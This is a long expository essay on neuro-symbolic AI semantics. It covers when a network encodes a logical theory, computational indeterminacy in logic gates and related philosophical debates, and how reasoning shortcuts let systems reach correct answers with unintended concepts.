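In the first update, the sum for h is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so h becomes 1. The sum for C is 0 − 1 = −1, so C becomes 0. In the second update, h is 1, so the sum for C is 1 − 1 = 0 and C becomes 1 again. The network then stays in a state where A and C are 1 and B is 0, which matches the program's fixed point. It reaches this state from all sixteen possible starting states in at most three updates.

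Although the program keeps C true throughout, C drops to 0 for one update because information from A and B has to pass through h before it reaches C. Two updates of the network correspond to one step of the program. After two updates, A is 1, B is 0, and C is 1 if and only if A or B was 1 at the start. Odense and d'Avila Garcez allow for such delays by counting a fixed number of updates as one step.

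### What counts as an encoding

The match between network and program depends on reading neuron A as sentence A and an activation of 1 as "true". Odense and d'Avila Garcez make this reading an explicit part of their definition, which has three ingredients:

- The *encoding map* i assigns a set of interpretations to each state. It is a set because a state may leave some sentences open. If the language also has a sentence D and the network has no neuron for it, a state can correspond to interpretations in which D is true and others in which D is false.
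- X_inf is the set of states that the network settles into. These may be stable states or a cycle that the network repeats forever.
- The *aggregation function* Agg combines the interpretations from all these states into a single set, usually by taking their union or their intersection.

Together they give the set of interpretations that the network represents:

M_N = Agg({i(x) : x in X_inf})

Let L be a set of sentences. The network is a *neural model* of L if M_N is not empty and every interpretation in it is a model of L. It is a *semantic encoding* of L if M_N also determines what L entails, meaning that for any other set of sentences L′, L entails L′ exactly when every interpretation in M_N is a model of L′. The usual way to prove this is to show that M_N contains exactly the models of L. The definition doesn't require this because, by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, some first-order theories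 have models of too many sizes for them to form a set.

The four-neuron network shows the difference between a semantic encoding and a neural model. In a language with only A, B and C, its stable state corresponds to one interpretation, which is the only model of the logic program, so the network is a semantic encoding of the program. But it is only a neural model of the corresponding sentences of ordinary logic, because B is false in the stable state and those sentences don't entail that B is false.

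The choice of aggregation function matters when a network settles into more than one state. Another example from Odense and d'Avila Garcez has two neurons, A and B. Each has a constant of 2, a connection to itself with weight −1, and a connection to the other with weight −1.5.

| State (A, B) | Sum for A | Sum for B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) |
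| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

Wherever it starts, this network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare it to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as a cube facing first one way and then the other. The state (0, 0) corresponds to the interpretations in which A and B are both false, and (1, 1) to those in which both are true. The union of these sets contains exactly the models of "A if and only if B", so under union the network encodes that sentence. The intersection is empty, because no interpretation makes A both true and false. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) point out in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* that choosing intersection produces an inconsistency.

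The network's weights and activations don't determine whether to use union or intersection. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use union when each of the settled states already corresponds to models of L, and intersection otherwise. This policy is sensible for designing a network to encode a known L, but it is less helpful for working out what an existing network encodes, because it requires already knowing L.

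### How much the wiring settles

Both examples use a *neurons-as-atoms* map. Each atom, a basic sentence such as A, has its own neuron, and a single function converts those neurons' activations into truth values. Without some restriction of this kind, any network with only one stable state would count as an encoding of any theory, because one could assign all the theory's models to that state.

Even with this restriction, there are six ways to assign the sentences A, B and C to the four-neuron network's three named neurons. Two of them, the intended assignment and the one that exchanges A and C, make the network a semantic encoding of the program. The neurons for A and C both have activation 1 in the stable state, so exchanging the two sentences doesn't change which sentences are true there. But under the exchanged assignment, the network implements a different program, with the rules "A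 if C" and "A if B" and the fact C.

The definition doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the states that a network settles into. For the same reason, the network counts as an encoding of a program that contains only the facts A and C. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022), the preprint of the same article, uses a stronger condition to prove that whole classes of networks encode logic programs. Under this condition, each step of the network must match a step of the program from every starting state. Only the intended assignment meets it. If all four neurons start at 0, two updates set neuron A to 1 and leave neuron C at 0, just as the program makes A true and leaves C false. Under the exchanged assignment, the network would make C true first.

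The stable state doesn't show whether the network follows the rule "C if B", because B is always 0 there. Suppose the weight from B to h fell from 1 to 0.9. With A at 0 and B at 1, the sum for h would be −0.1, and h would become 0. The network would no longer follow the rule, but its stable state would be the same, and it would still satisfy the definition of a semantic encoding. One would have to start the network in an unusual state or intervene on B to find the damage.

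The complete dynamics therefore identify which neuron corresponds to each of A, B and C, and they identify the program, apart from redundant rules. But they don't make A about rain, just as the entailments between p and q didn't make p about the weather. Neuron A has no connection to the weather, since its constant keeps it at 1 whether or not it is raining.

The wiring of the two-neuron network determines less about what its neurons mean. The neurons have identical constants and identical connections, so exchanging them is an automorphism, and nothing in the network makes one of them A and the other B. The exchange doesn't affect whether "A if and only if B" is true. But if someone reads 1 as "true" for the first neuron and as "false" for the second, the network encodes the sentence that exactly one of A and B is true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez's definition of a neurons-as-atoms map excludes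 this reading because it requires the same conversion for every neuron, though the network would run the same way under either reading.

The framework gives the neuron h no interpretation, although h could naturally be said to stand for "A or B", given what activates it and what it causes. The framework divides neurons into *visible* and *hidden* ones, and two states that differ only in their hidden neurons, such as h, must correspond to the same interpretations. d'Avila Garcez and Odense mention that one might derive interpretations for hidden neurons from their neighbours, but their definition doesn't do so. This matters little for this network, because someone could remove h and connect A and B directly to C with weights of 1, and the remaining three neurons would encode the same program. In an image classifier, however, almost all the neurons lie between the pixels and the scores. A "cat"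 unit in the middle of such a network has no meaning in this framework, whatever it responds to, unless someone chooses to count it as visible.

### One neuron for many statements

A neurons-as-atoms map needs at least one neuron for every atom in the theory. First-order languages can have infinitely many atoms, because a predicate such as "cat" may apply to infinitely many objects. *Distributed-atoms* maps avoid needing a neuron for each atom by using some neurons to specify the objects and others to give the truth values.

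Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate this with four objects, a, b, c and d, and two predicates, R₁ and R₂. These give eight atoms, but the network has only four neurons. The first two hold a code for an object: (1, 1) for a, (1, 0) for b, (0, 1) for c and (0, 0) for d. The other two hold the truth values of R₁ and R₂ for that object. Both truth values are 1 if at least one code neuron is 1.

A single state now covers only one object. For example, the state (1, 0, 1, 1) makes R₁(b) and R₂(b) true and leaves the other six atoms open. Each of the four codes has its own stable state, and these should be combined by intersection, which keeps only the interpretations that fit all four. In the one interpretation that remains, both predicates apply to a, b and c, and neither applies to d. This is the only model of the theory that Odense and d'Avila Garcez set out to encode: R₁ applies to a, b and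 c but not to d, and R₁ and R₂ always apply to the same objects.

There are 24 ways to assign the four names to the four codes and two ways to assign the predicates to their neurons, which makes 48 combinations. The theory is true only in the twelve that give d the code (0, 0). The network distinguishes d from the other objects, but only the table of codes determines which of the other three is a.

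For larger domains, a network can compute a predicate as a function of its input. d'Avila Garcez and Odense give the example of a network that takes two images of handwritten digits and outputs 1 if the first digit is smaller. One output neuron represents the relation "smaller than", and the pixel values specify the objects. Each pair of images determines the truth value of one atom, and the intersection over all pairs is an interpretation of the whole relation.

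An ordinary image classifier fits the same pattern. Its training set becomes a theory with sentences such as cat(photo 17), and training searches for weights that make these sentences true. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense note, the theory doesn't entail anything about photographs outside the training set. Networks generalize to other photographs because they tend to treat similar inputs alike, which is an assumption about data rather than a principle of logic.

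This approach connects the logic to the data neatly, but it relies on a convenient domain in which "cat" applies to arrays of pixel values, not animals. If the network gives a high score to a photograph of a fox, "cat" applies to that photograph in the interpretation the network represents. This counts as an error only because people have another theory, in which the photograph doesn't show a cat. The formalism doesn't include the causal link between a cat and its photograph, or the labelling of the photographs.

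### Building logic into a network

D'Avila Garcez and Odense sort the many ways of getting logic into a network into four families. In a *strong encoding*, someone sets the weights to implement a theory, as in the four-neuron network. An early example is KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik described in 1994. It turns rules without negation into the layers of a network, as long as no chain of rules leads from a sentence back to itself. Its successor, CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming), also handles negation and circular chains. CILP's input and output neurons represent atoms, and it has one hidden neuron for each rule. Its output becomes its next input, so each pass through the network performs one step of the program. An activation above a threshold counts as true, one below the negative of that threshold as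 false, and anything in between as unknown. Some programs never reach a fixed point. For example, "A if not A" makes A switch between true and false forever.

Both systems replace the abrupt step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that training can start from the weights the designer has set. The designer can prove that the network encodes the rules before training, but as d'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge, nothing guarantees that it will still encode them afterward.

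In an *equivalence*, every network of a certain type corresponds to a theory in a certain logic, and every theory in that logic corresponds to a network. The classic case links Hopfield networks with penalty logic. A Hopfield network consists of neurons with activations of 0 or 1, and the weight between two neurons is the same in both directions. The weights give each state a number called its energy, which never increases when neurons update one at a time. Penalty logic assigns a penalty to each sentence. An interpretation incurs the penalty of every sentence it makes false, and the models are the interpretations with the lowest total. Suppose "A or B" has a penalty of 3 and "not B" has a penalty of 2. Making both A and B false incurs a penalty of 3, and making B true incurs a penalty of 2 whether A is true or false. Making A true and B false incurs no penalty, so this is the only model.

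Gadi Pinkas proved that for any Hopfield network, some theory's penalties rank the states exactly as the network's energies do, and that every theory has such a network. But a network can get stuck in a state where changing any one neuron would raise the energy, even though another state has lower energy. It then settles on an interpretation that isn't a model. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore count a Hopfield network as a semantic encoding only if it always reaches the lowest energy.

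d'Avila Garcez and Odense also list transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as an equivalence. They rely on a result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal about transformers that sort strings of tokens into two classes. First-order logic can describe how they do so if one adds a quantifier for "more than half of the positions". With this quantifier one can express, for example, that most letters of a string are b. Among strings of three letters from a and b, this is true of abb, bab, bba and bbb. The result is striking, but the sentences it concerns describe which token appears at which position. A sentence of this kind can pick out every string that contains the word "cat" without being about cats.

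A *soft encoding* puts the logic into the training procedure. Breaking a rule increases the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. Logic Tensor Networks, a prominent example, represent objects as lists of numbers and predicates as functions that turn such a list into a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Fixed formulas then give the degrees of longer sentences. Commonly, the degree of "not P" is 1 minus the degree of P, and the degree of "P or Q" is the larger of the two degrees. The sentence "if it is a cat, it is an animal" is equivalent to "it is not a cat or it is an animal". If an object is a cat to degree 0.9 and an animal to degree 0.6, the sentence's degree is the larger of 0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.6. Training can raise this by increasing the degree for "animal" or by lowering the degree for "cat" below 0.4. A network that gives every object a degree of 0 for "cat" satisfies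 the rule perfectly.

Labelled examples make that solution less likely. When the examples and the rules conflict, training finds a compromise, and the network may satisfy the rules only approximately. Researchers quantify how close it comes with a *fidelity measure*, a number from 0 to 1 that equals 1 exactly when the network is a neural model of the theory. One version uses probabilities. If a network gives three sentences the independent probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, its fidelity to a theory that makes the first two true and the third false is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. Another version uses degrees of truth. Suppose a theory requires "A or B" to be true to a degree of at least 0.75, and "not A or not B" to at least 0.5. The alternating two-neuron network falls short of the first requirement by 0.75 in the state (0, 0) and of the second by 0.5 in the state (1, 1). Its fidelity is 1 minus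 the larger shortfall, or 0.25.

A trained network with a fidelity of 1 may still not use the intended concepts. Networks sometimes satisfy all the rules with outputs that track something else, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

In a *hard encoding*, the architecture guarantees that a rule holds whatever the weights are. For example, many classifiers end in a *softmax* layer, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and then select the label with the largest number. If Yᵢ is the sentence "the ith label applies", this enforces the rule that each Yᵢ is true if and only if all the others are false, even before training. Even if a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, the network represents it as showing only one of them.

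The softmax rule treats all labels alike, so it does not determine which output means "cat". The rule would hold equally well if the developers' list of names were reordered. It also depends on reading the selected output as true. If the selected output were read as false and the rest as true, the same layer would encode the rule that exactly one label does not apply.

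## One circuit that computes both AND and OR

The weights of the four-neuron network identify the program it runs only once someone has decided which activation means "true". So far, 1 has meant "true". Suppose instead that 0 means "true" and 1 means "false" in every neuron. Neuron B always settles at 0, so sentence B is now true, while sentence A is now false. Two updates set neuron C to 0 only if neurons A and B both started at 0, so sentence C becomes true only if sentences A and B were both true. The network now runs a program with the fact B and the rule "C if A and B", and it matches this program from every starting state, just as it matched the original one.

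Philosophers call this problem *computational indeterminacy*. A device is computationally indeterminate if a complete physical description of it leaves open which function it computes. Philosophers usually study it in logic gates, the small circuits that computers are made of, because a gate's whole behaviour fits in one table.

### Three voltage bands

The philosopher Oron Shagrir devised the best-known example in 2001. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf describe it in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2024) as an electronic circuit with two inputs and one output. Each voltage is low (1–2 volts), middle (3–4 volts) or high (5–6 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Describing the circuit with only two values requires grouping the middle band with either the low or the high band. In this table, T stands for the group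 that contains the high band and F for the one that contains the low band.

| Inputs, in either order | Output | Middle grouped with high | Middle grouped with low |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | F, F → F | F, F → F |
| low, middle | middle | F, T → T | F, F → F |
| low, high | middle | F, T → T | F, T → F |
| middle, middle | middle | T, T → T | F, F → F |
| middle, high | middle | T, T → T | F, T → F |
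| high, high | high | T, T → T | T, T → T |

If T means "true", the third column is the truth table for OR and the fourth is the truth table for AND. Grouping low with high doesn't work. Two low inputs give a low output, but a low and a high input give a middle one, so inputs from the same group would lead to outputs in different groups. The circuit therefore rules out some descriptions but is consistent with OR, AND and the original three-valued table.

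If we keep the middle band grouped with the high one but swap "true" and "false", the circuit that computed OR now computes AND. The output is low only if both inputs are low, and low now means "true", so the output is true only if both inputs are true.

| | High means "true" | High means "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Middle grouped with high | OR | AND |
| Middle grouped with low | AND | OR |

*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, 2021) separates the two choices. *Functional indeterminacy* concerns which physical states count as the same, and *interpretative indeterminacy* concerns what the grouped states stand for. The two are easy to confuse in Shagrir's circuit because both lead to AND and OR. The paper therefore uses another gate, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Grouping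 middle with high gives OR, while grouping middle with low gives a function that is true when exactly one input is true. Swapping "true" and "false" can't turn one of these functions into the other.

Most networks have graded activations, so describing them as true or false always means grouping values together. Papayannopoulos and colleagues also describe a gate that multiplies its input voltages. If voltages above 0.5 count as true and lower ones as false, the gate computes AND on the voltages it receives. The two descriptions are compatible because the second is a coarser version of the first.

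Some logical functions, such as "not" and a majority vote among three inputs, stay the same when "true" and "false" are swapped in both inputs and outputs. Logicians call these functions *self-dual*, and Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, point out that any circuit built only from self-dual parts is also self-dual. Numbers can be reinterpreted in a similar way. If someone reads every number x in an adding device as 2ˣ, then 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8, and the device multiplies. Engineers used slide rules this way for centuries, multiplying numbers by adding lengths on a logarithmic scale.

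Exchanging 0 and 1 turns AND into OR, turns OR into AND and leaves NOT unchanged. *Computational Individuation*, a paper on how to tell computations apart, treats this exchange as an automorphism. It argues that if only structure distinguishes the digits, and the structure is the same after the exchange, then there is only one digit, which is absurd. This goes too far, because the exchange only shows that structure doesn't determine which digit is which. There are still two digits, since the output of a NOT gate always differs from its input.

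### Searle's wall and Putnam's rock

The three-band circuit allows a handful of descriptions, but Searle claimed that a large enough object allows every description. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he wrote that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word-processing program of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same form as the program. A big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs. With the Chinese room, he had argued that rules for handling symbols don't give the symbols meaning. Here he argued that nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one, because physics describes voltages and molecules, and people assign the 0s and 1s to them.

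Searle didn't say how to find Wordstar in the wall, but Putnam gave a method in 1988. Chalmers (1996) describes it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before arguing against it. A *finite-state automaton* is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. The example here is an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total physical state twice.

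1. Let s₁ be the collection of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s₇.
2. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
3. Map a to A and b to B.

In those seven minutes the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. Putnam concluded that running the right program can't be what gives something a mind, since every rock runs every program of this kind.

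D'Avila Garcez and Odense gave the name "Wordstar problem" to the corresponding difficulty with encoding maps. If the map is unrestricted, even the four-neuron network can encode Euclid's geometry, but the map would then contain all the geometry, and the network would supply only a state to attach it to.

### What Chalmers's reply removes

Putnam's recipe describes only what the rock did, while an automaton's rules specify what would happen from any of its states. Chalmers argues that the rock fails this requirement in two ways. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have passed into a state that belongs to neither a nor b, so even the transitions it made weren't reliable. And if the automaton also has a rule that D follows C, the recipe doesn't specify which states of the rock correspond to C, let alone ensure that they would lead to D.

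Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, makes the weaker claim that any open system can match the states an automaton goes through in one particular run. That may matter for theories on which running a program produces experience, but it is not enough to give those states content. A recording of a classifier's activations for one photograph matches one run perfectly, but it would not change if someone held up a different photograph.

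Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is still too easy to meet. Suppose a device has a clock that ticks reliably and a dial that stays where someone sets it. The four-neuron network has sixteen possible states, so the dial has sixteen positions, one for each starting state. "Dial at 5, tick 2" stands for the state that the network reaches from the fifth starting state after two updates. Wherever someone sets the dial, each tick takes the device to a combination that stands for the correct next state. A device with only a clock and a dial therefore satisfies every "what if" in the rules.

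To exclude cases like this, Chalmers turns to automata whose states have several components. A physical system has to have a separate part for each component, and these parts have to affect one another as the rules specify. The blog post *Causal Topology* (2019) quotes his remark that finite automata of this kind have no more computational power than ordinary ones. However, a physical system has to meet much stricter conditions to implement them. The four-neuron network meets these conditions because it has a separate unit for each activation and the units influence one another through their connections. The clock and dial don't meet them because no part of the device holds the activation of neuron A, so nobody can change that activation alone and see how h changes. Neurons-as-atoms maps impose part of the same requirement by giving each sentence its own neuron.

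These conditions rule out the wall and the rock, but the three-band circuit satisfies them under both groupings. Its inputs and output are separate wires, and both truth tables hold for any allowed input voltages. Papayannopoulos and his co-authors note that Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this alarming. Swapping "true" and "false" also satisfies the conditions, as the reversed reading of the four-neuron network shows.

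Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation, one that took causal relations into account, could probably block the result that a wall runs Wordstar. He thought treating a physical state as a symbol would still depend on an observer. Chalmers's conditions leave the observer a much smaller role than Searle wanted. An observer may still have to choose between AND and OR, but the circuit limits the choice to those two and can't be interpreted as running Wordstar.

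### Choosing among the remaining descriptions

On *mechanistic* accounts, what a device computes depends on its parts and how they work together. Marcin Miłkowski's version, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense summarise it, requires relations among the physical parts to preserve the relations among the parts of the computation. This requirement excludes arbitrary maps for much the same reason as Chalmers's conditions do, but it still allows both groupings.

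Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a system usually performs its *maximal task*, the one that uses all the distinctions among its inputs and outputs. On this view, the three-band circuit would compute the table with three values. Fresco and colleagues object that engineers often include more than a task needs. The arithmetic unit of a processor, for instance, has extra inputs for selecting among operations and in many contexts doesn't perform its maximal task. Piccinini also looks at a device's immediate surroundings, so Fresco's group considers the circuit connected to a robotic arm. A low output moves the arm by less than 45 degrees, a middle output by 45 to 90 degrees, and a high output by more. The arm doesn't settle what the circuit computes, because someone would still have to decide whether 60 degrees counts as moving, just as they had to decide whether 3 volts counts as high.

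Connecting the output to a lamp instead would help settle the grouping. If the lamp lights only above 4.5 volts, it lights only when both inputs are high, and the difference between low and middle no longer affects anything downstream. If it lights above 2.5 volts, it lights unless both inputs are low. Fresco and his co-authors agree that a later component can settle the grouping, provided that what that component computes is itself settled. In a trained network, the weights leading out of a unit can have the same effect as the lamp's threshold, so experiments can often address this part of the problem.

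Joe Dewhurst takes the mechanistic approach to its limit and identifies a computation with the physical voltages. This leaves no indeterminacy, because he treats the choice between AND and OR as a separate question about logic. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf object that two AND gates that work at different voltages would then compute different functions, while an AND gate and an OR gate would compute the same function if they were physically alike. We could also no longer say that the same trained network runs on two different kinds of chip, which seems a serious drawback.

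### The gate that moves an arm

On *semantic* accounts, the content of the physical states determines which function they compute. Shagrir defends this view in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* against the philosopher Frances Egan, who thinks that a computational theory describes a system's causal organisation and the mathematical function it computes. She regards more specific contents, such as "pressure on the left side", as a gloss that people add because it is useful.

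Shagrir's example is a gate with only two voltage bands, whose output is high if at least one input is high. The inputs come from pressure sensors on the left and right of an arm's gripping surface, and there are two ways to connect them:

| | A touched sensor sends | The arm moves if the output is | The arm moves if the touch is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wiring | high voltage | high | either side or both |
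| Second wiring | low voltage | low | both sides |

According to Shagrir, OR explains the movement under the first wiring and AND explains it under the second. The gate is the same in both, so something outside it must determine which function it computes. He proposes that what the voltages represent determines the function, since high voltage represents pressure in one case and low voltage does in the other.

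Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the two cases differ causally. The sensors send different voltages, and the gate's internal organisation determines how it responds. Once we have specified what the gate does at each voltage, there is nothing left for content to resolve.

Egan is right that anyone with the wiring diagram can predict every movement of the arm without mentioning representation, and Shagrir is right that the diagram has to extend beyond the gate. But someone who accepts the whole diagram and the contents Shagrir assigns still doesn't have to say "AND". Under the second wiring, a high voltage means that a side is clear. The gate's output is high if the left side *or* the right side is clear, and the arm moves when neither side is clear. This is the same as saying that the arm moves when the left side *and* the right side are touched.

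For a gate on a workbench, AND and OR are different claims about what the voltages do. Once sensors connect the gate to the world, both descriptions state the same fact about touch. The connection to the world therefore determines most of the meaning, and choosing between AND and OR adds little. This supports Egan's view but also creates a problem for it. She includes the mathematical function in the theory proper, and if the choice between AND and OR makes no causal difference, that function looks like a gloss too. Shagrir raises this problem in his comment, and she doesn't resolve it in her reply.

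The semantic account also creates a problem for explaining meaning by computational role. If an activation's content determines what the network computes, then that computation can't be what gives the activation its content. Describing the role in terms of voltages or activations, as the wiring diagram does, avoids this circularity, but then the external content has to come from somewhere else.

### Functions and tasks

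Fresco, Artiga and Wolf look for an external fact that isn't already a meaning, and appeal to *teleofunctions*, the effects for which selection has preserved a mechanism. They consider what a device does in its wider environment only if its internal organisation doesn't settle what it computes.

They imagine plankton with two light receptors, whose behaviour follows the same table as the three-band circuit. The animal drifts when there is no light on either receptor, swims upward when there is bright light on both, and moves sideways in every other case. If selection favoured this mechanism because it brings the animal up to food near the surface, only upward movement counts as success, and the mechanism computes AND. If selection favoured it because it spreads the animals out when they compete for food, any movement counts as success, and it computes OR. The mechanism may have both functions,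 and then it computes both AND and OR.

Like teleosemantics, this account allows for error. Plankton that swim upward in complete darkness have miscomputed, while on a purely physical account they have only done something different. It also has the same drawback, because what a mechanism computes depends on its past. Fresco and his co-authors accept that two physically identical animals could compute different functions if one contained a part that had appeared by chance. Two networks with identical weights could differ in the same way, and nobody could tell from the weights which was which. In practice, a network's developers usually know how they trained it.

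Functions alone don't produce content, since a heart has a function but isn't about anything. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), adds the missing part. He thinks that two things jointly fix a state's content:

- An *exploitable relation* connects the state to the world. It may be a correlation, as between a voltage and a touch, or a correspondence of structure, as between a map and a city.
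- A *task function* is an outcome that the system brings about robustly, from various inputs and in various conditions, and that evolution, learning or design has stabilised.

The content comes from the relation that explains how the system performs its task. Suppose designers built the arm with the second wiring to lift boxes without dropping them. A low output correlates with touch on both sides, and also with less heat in the output wire. Only the correlation with touch explains why the boxes stay up, so the low output represents that something is touching both sides. The task is the only reason to prefer this correlation to the one with heat, but the correlation is also needed, because without it nothing in the arm would carry information about boxes.

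Shea's account can also settle the grouping in the three-band circuit. If an arm raised by 60 degrees still drops the box, the middle band belongs with the low one. The answer depends on what happens to the box and what the arm is for, so nobody has to write a table of meanings. This makes Shea's account the most promising of these restrictions for trained networks, which have both internal states that correlate with their inputs and a training process that stabilises certain outcomes. D'Avila Garcez and Odense draw on a similar idea when they suggest that an encoding matters if it is relevant to a network's ability to learn its dataset, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet produced general conditions for when it is.

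Shea's account still needs a task that separates the candidate contents. Training photographs in which every cat lies on a sofa don't provide one.

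## A neuro-symbolic system that gets the answers right and the concepts wrong

If people have written down the rules that use a concept, they can count how many different contents the concept could have that are consistent with the training task. Researchers have done this for a common type of two-part neuro-symbolic system. The first part, the *concept extractor*, is a neural network that turns an image into values for a few named concepts, such as which digit the image shows or whether it contains a pedestrian. The second is a fixed set of rules that derives an answer from those values. During training, people supply the right answer for each image but usually not the right concepts, because labelling every concept takes a lot of work.

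A neuro-symbolic system can give accurate answers that comply with its rules even though its concepts respond to the wrong things. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *reasoning shortcut*. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) linked shortcuts to the lowest points of the loss. Once a network has reached the lowest possible loss through a shortcut, training no longer corrects it.

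The names in the rules make shortcuts easy to overlook. A programmer who adds two digits in ordinary code can call a variable "left digit" and make sure it holds the left digit. In the two-part system, the name appears only in the rules, and training determines what the concept responds to. The network might use the "left digit" concept for the right digit instead, since that doesn't change the sum.

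In a simplified driving task, the images come from a dashboard camera, and the rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose that for one image the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and treats the two as independent. One family of systems, which includes the programming language DeepProbLog, adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to an answer:

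P(answer | image) = Σ P(c | image), summed over every combination c from which the rules derive the answer

The answer is "go" only when there is no red light and no pedestrian. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. If "stop" is the right answer, training adjusts the weights to bring 0.92 closer to 1. But if the network had given 0.2 to "red light" and 0.9 to "pedestrian", the probability of "stop" would also have been 0.92, so the loss doesn't depend on which of the two concepts gets the high probability.

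### Two digits and two bits

A system can add two handwritten digits by applying the same network to each image separately. If images of 2 and 4 appear in the training data only together, with the sum 6, the network can classify every 2 as any digit a from 0 to 6 and every 4 as 6 − a. Only one of these seven options, a = 2, is the intended one. The other six also give the correct sum, but they get both digits wrong.

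More sums narrow this down. If the data also contain a 2 and a 3 with the sum 5, the network has to read the 3 as 5 − a, which excludes a = 6 and leaves six readings. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyse a task called MNIST-Half, which adds the sums 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1. These force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. If the network must also give different digits different values, a cannot be 0 or 1, because those values are taken by the digits 0 and 1. It cannot be 3, because the 4 would also be read as 3, and it cannot be 4 or 5, because the 3 would be read as 1 or 0. This leaves only the intended reading, a = 2.

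In other tasks, even complete data leave a shortcut. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, its answers are still correct for all four pairs of bits, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. A larger training set therefore wouldn't help.

If the task is to add the bits instead, swapping 0 and 1 fails, because two zeros would give 2 and two ones would give 0. Addition tells the bits apart only because people have already fixed what the answers mean. Swapping the answers 0 and 2 as well makes every sum correct again, since (1 − x) + (1 − y) = 2 − (x + y). This is the same kind of permutation that leaves every sentence of a logical theory true.

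The XOR shortcut is a fairly mild mistake. The network sorts the images perfectly, and swapping two names afterwards would correct it, as with the text file of an image classifier. The same is true if the network reads 2 and 4 as 1 and 5. But if it reads both as 3, renaming can't help, because the concept values no longer distinguish 2 from 4. Marconato and colleagues make the same point about researchers who let a network find its own concepts and match them with names later. This works if the network has only shuffled the concepts or recoded them in a reversible way, but it fails if the network has merged them.

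In logic programming terms, the unintended readings satisfy every rule but aren't the model the designer had in mind. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes them from a more trivial shortcut, familiar from soft encodings, in which a network satisfies a rule about cats by classifying nothing as a cat.

### Counting the readings

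Let g be the true combination of concepts behind an image, such as the bits (0, 1), and let β(g) be the answer that the rules derive from it. A reading α is a function that turns each true combination into the one the network reports. It fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in the data.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to count shortcuts, which is to take the number of fitting readings that the network can learn and subtract one for the intended reading.

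If the network processes both bits of the XOR task together, it can read each pair as any pair with the same answer. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the answer 0, so each can be read as either one, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The other two pairs also allow four, so 4 × 4 = 16 readings get every answer right. One is the intended reading, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to apply the same function to each bit separately, only four functions are possible. Two of them always return the same bit and get some answers wrong. The other two are the intended reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1, which is the only shortcut left.

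If M combinations lead to the same answer, a network that sees the whole input can read each one as any of the M, which gives M^M possible mappings. In the driving task, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are 1 × 3³ = 27 readings that fit. For two digits with the sum 9, M is 10, so that answer alone allows 10¹⁰, or ten billion, readings.

A network without restrictions on what it can learn will be free of shortcuts only if each answer follows from exactly one combination of concepts. For example, the rule 2x + y gives a different answer for each of the four possible pairs of bits. But then the answer is a label for the concepts in another notation, so people have still supplied the concepts.

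Restricting the network relaxes this condition. If it reads each digit separately with the same function, and the data include every pair of digits, then addition leaves no shortcuts. For example, the network has to read two 2s as the same number, and because their sum is 4, that number must be 2.

A network can also divide its probability among several readings. According to a 2025 theorem by Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues review, ruling out every definite shortcut also rules out these mixtures, as long as mixing concepts that give different answers doesn't make the rules layer more confident. Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog meet this condition.

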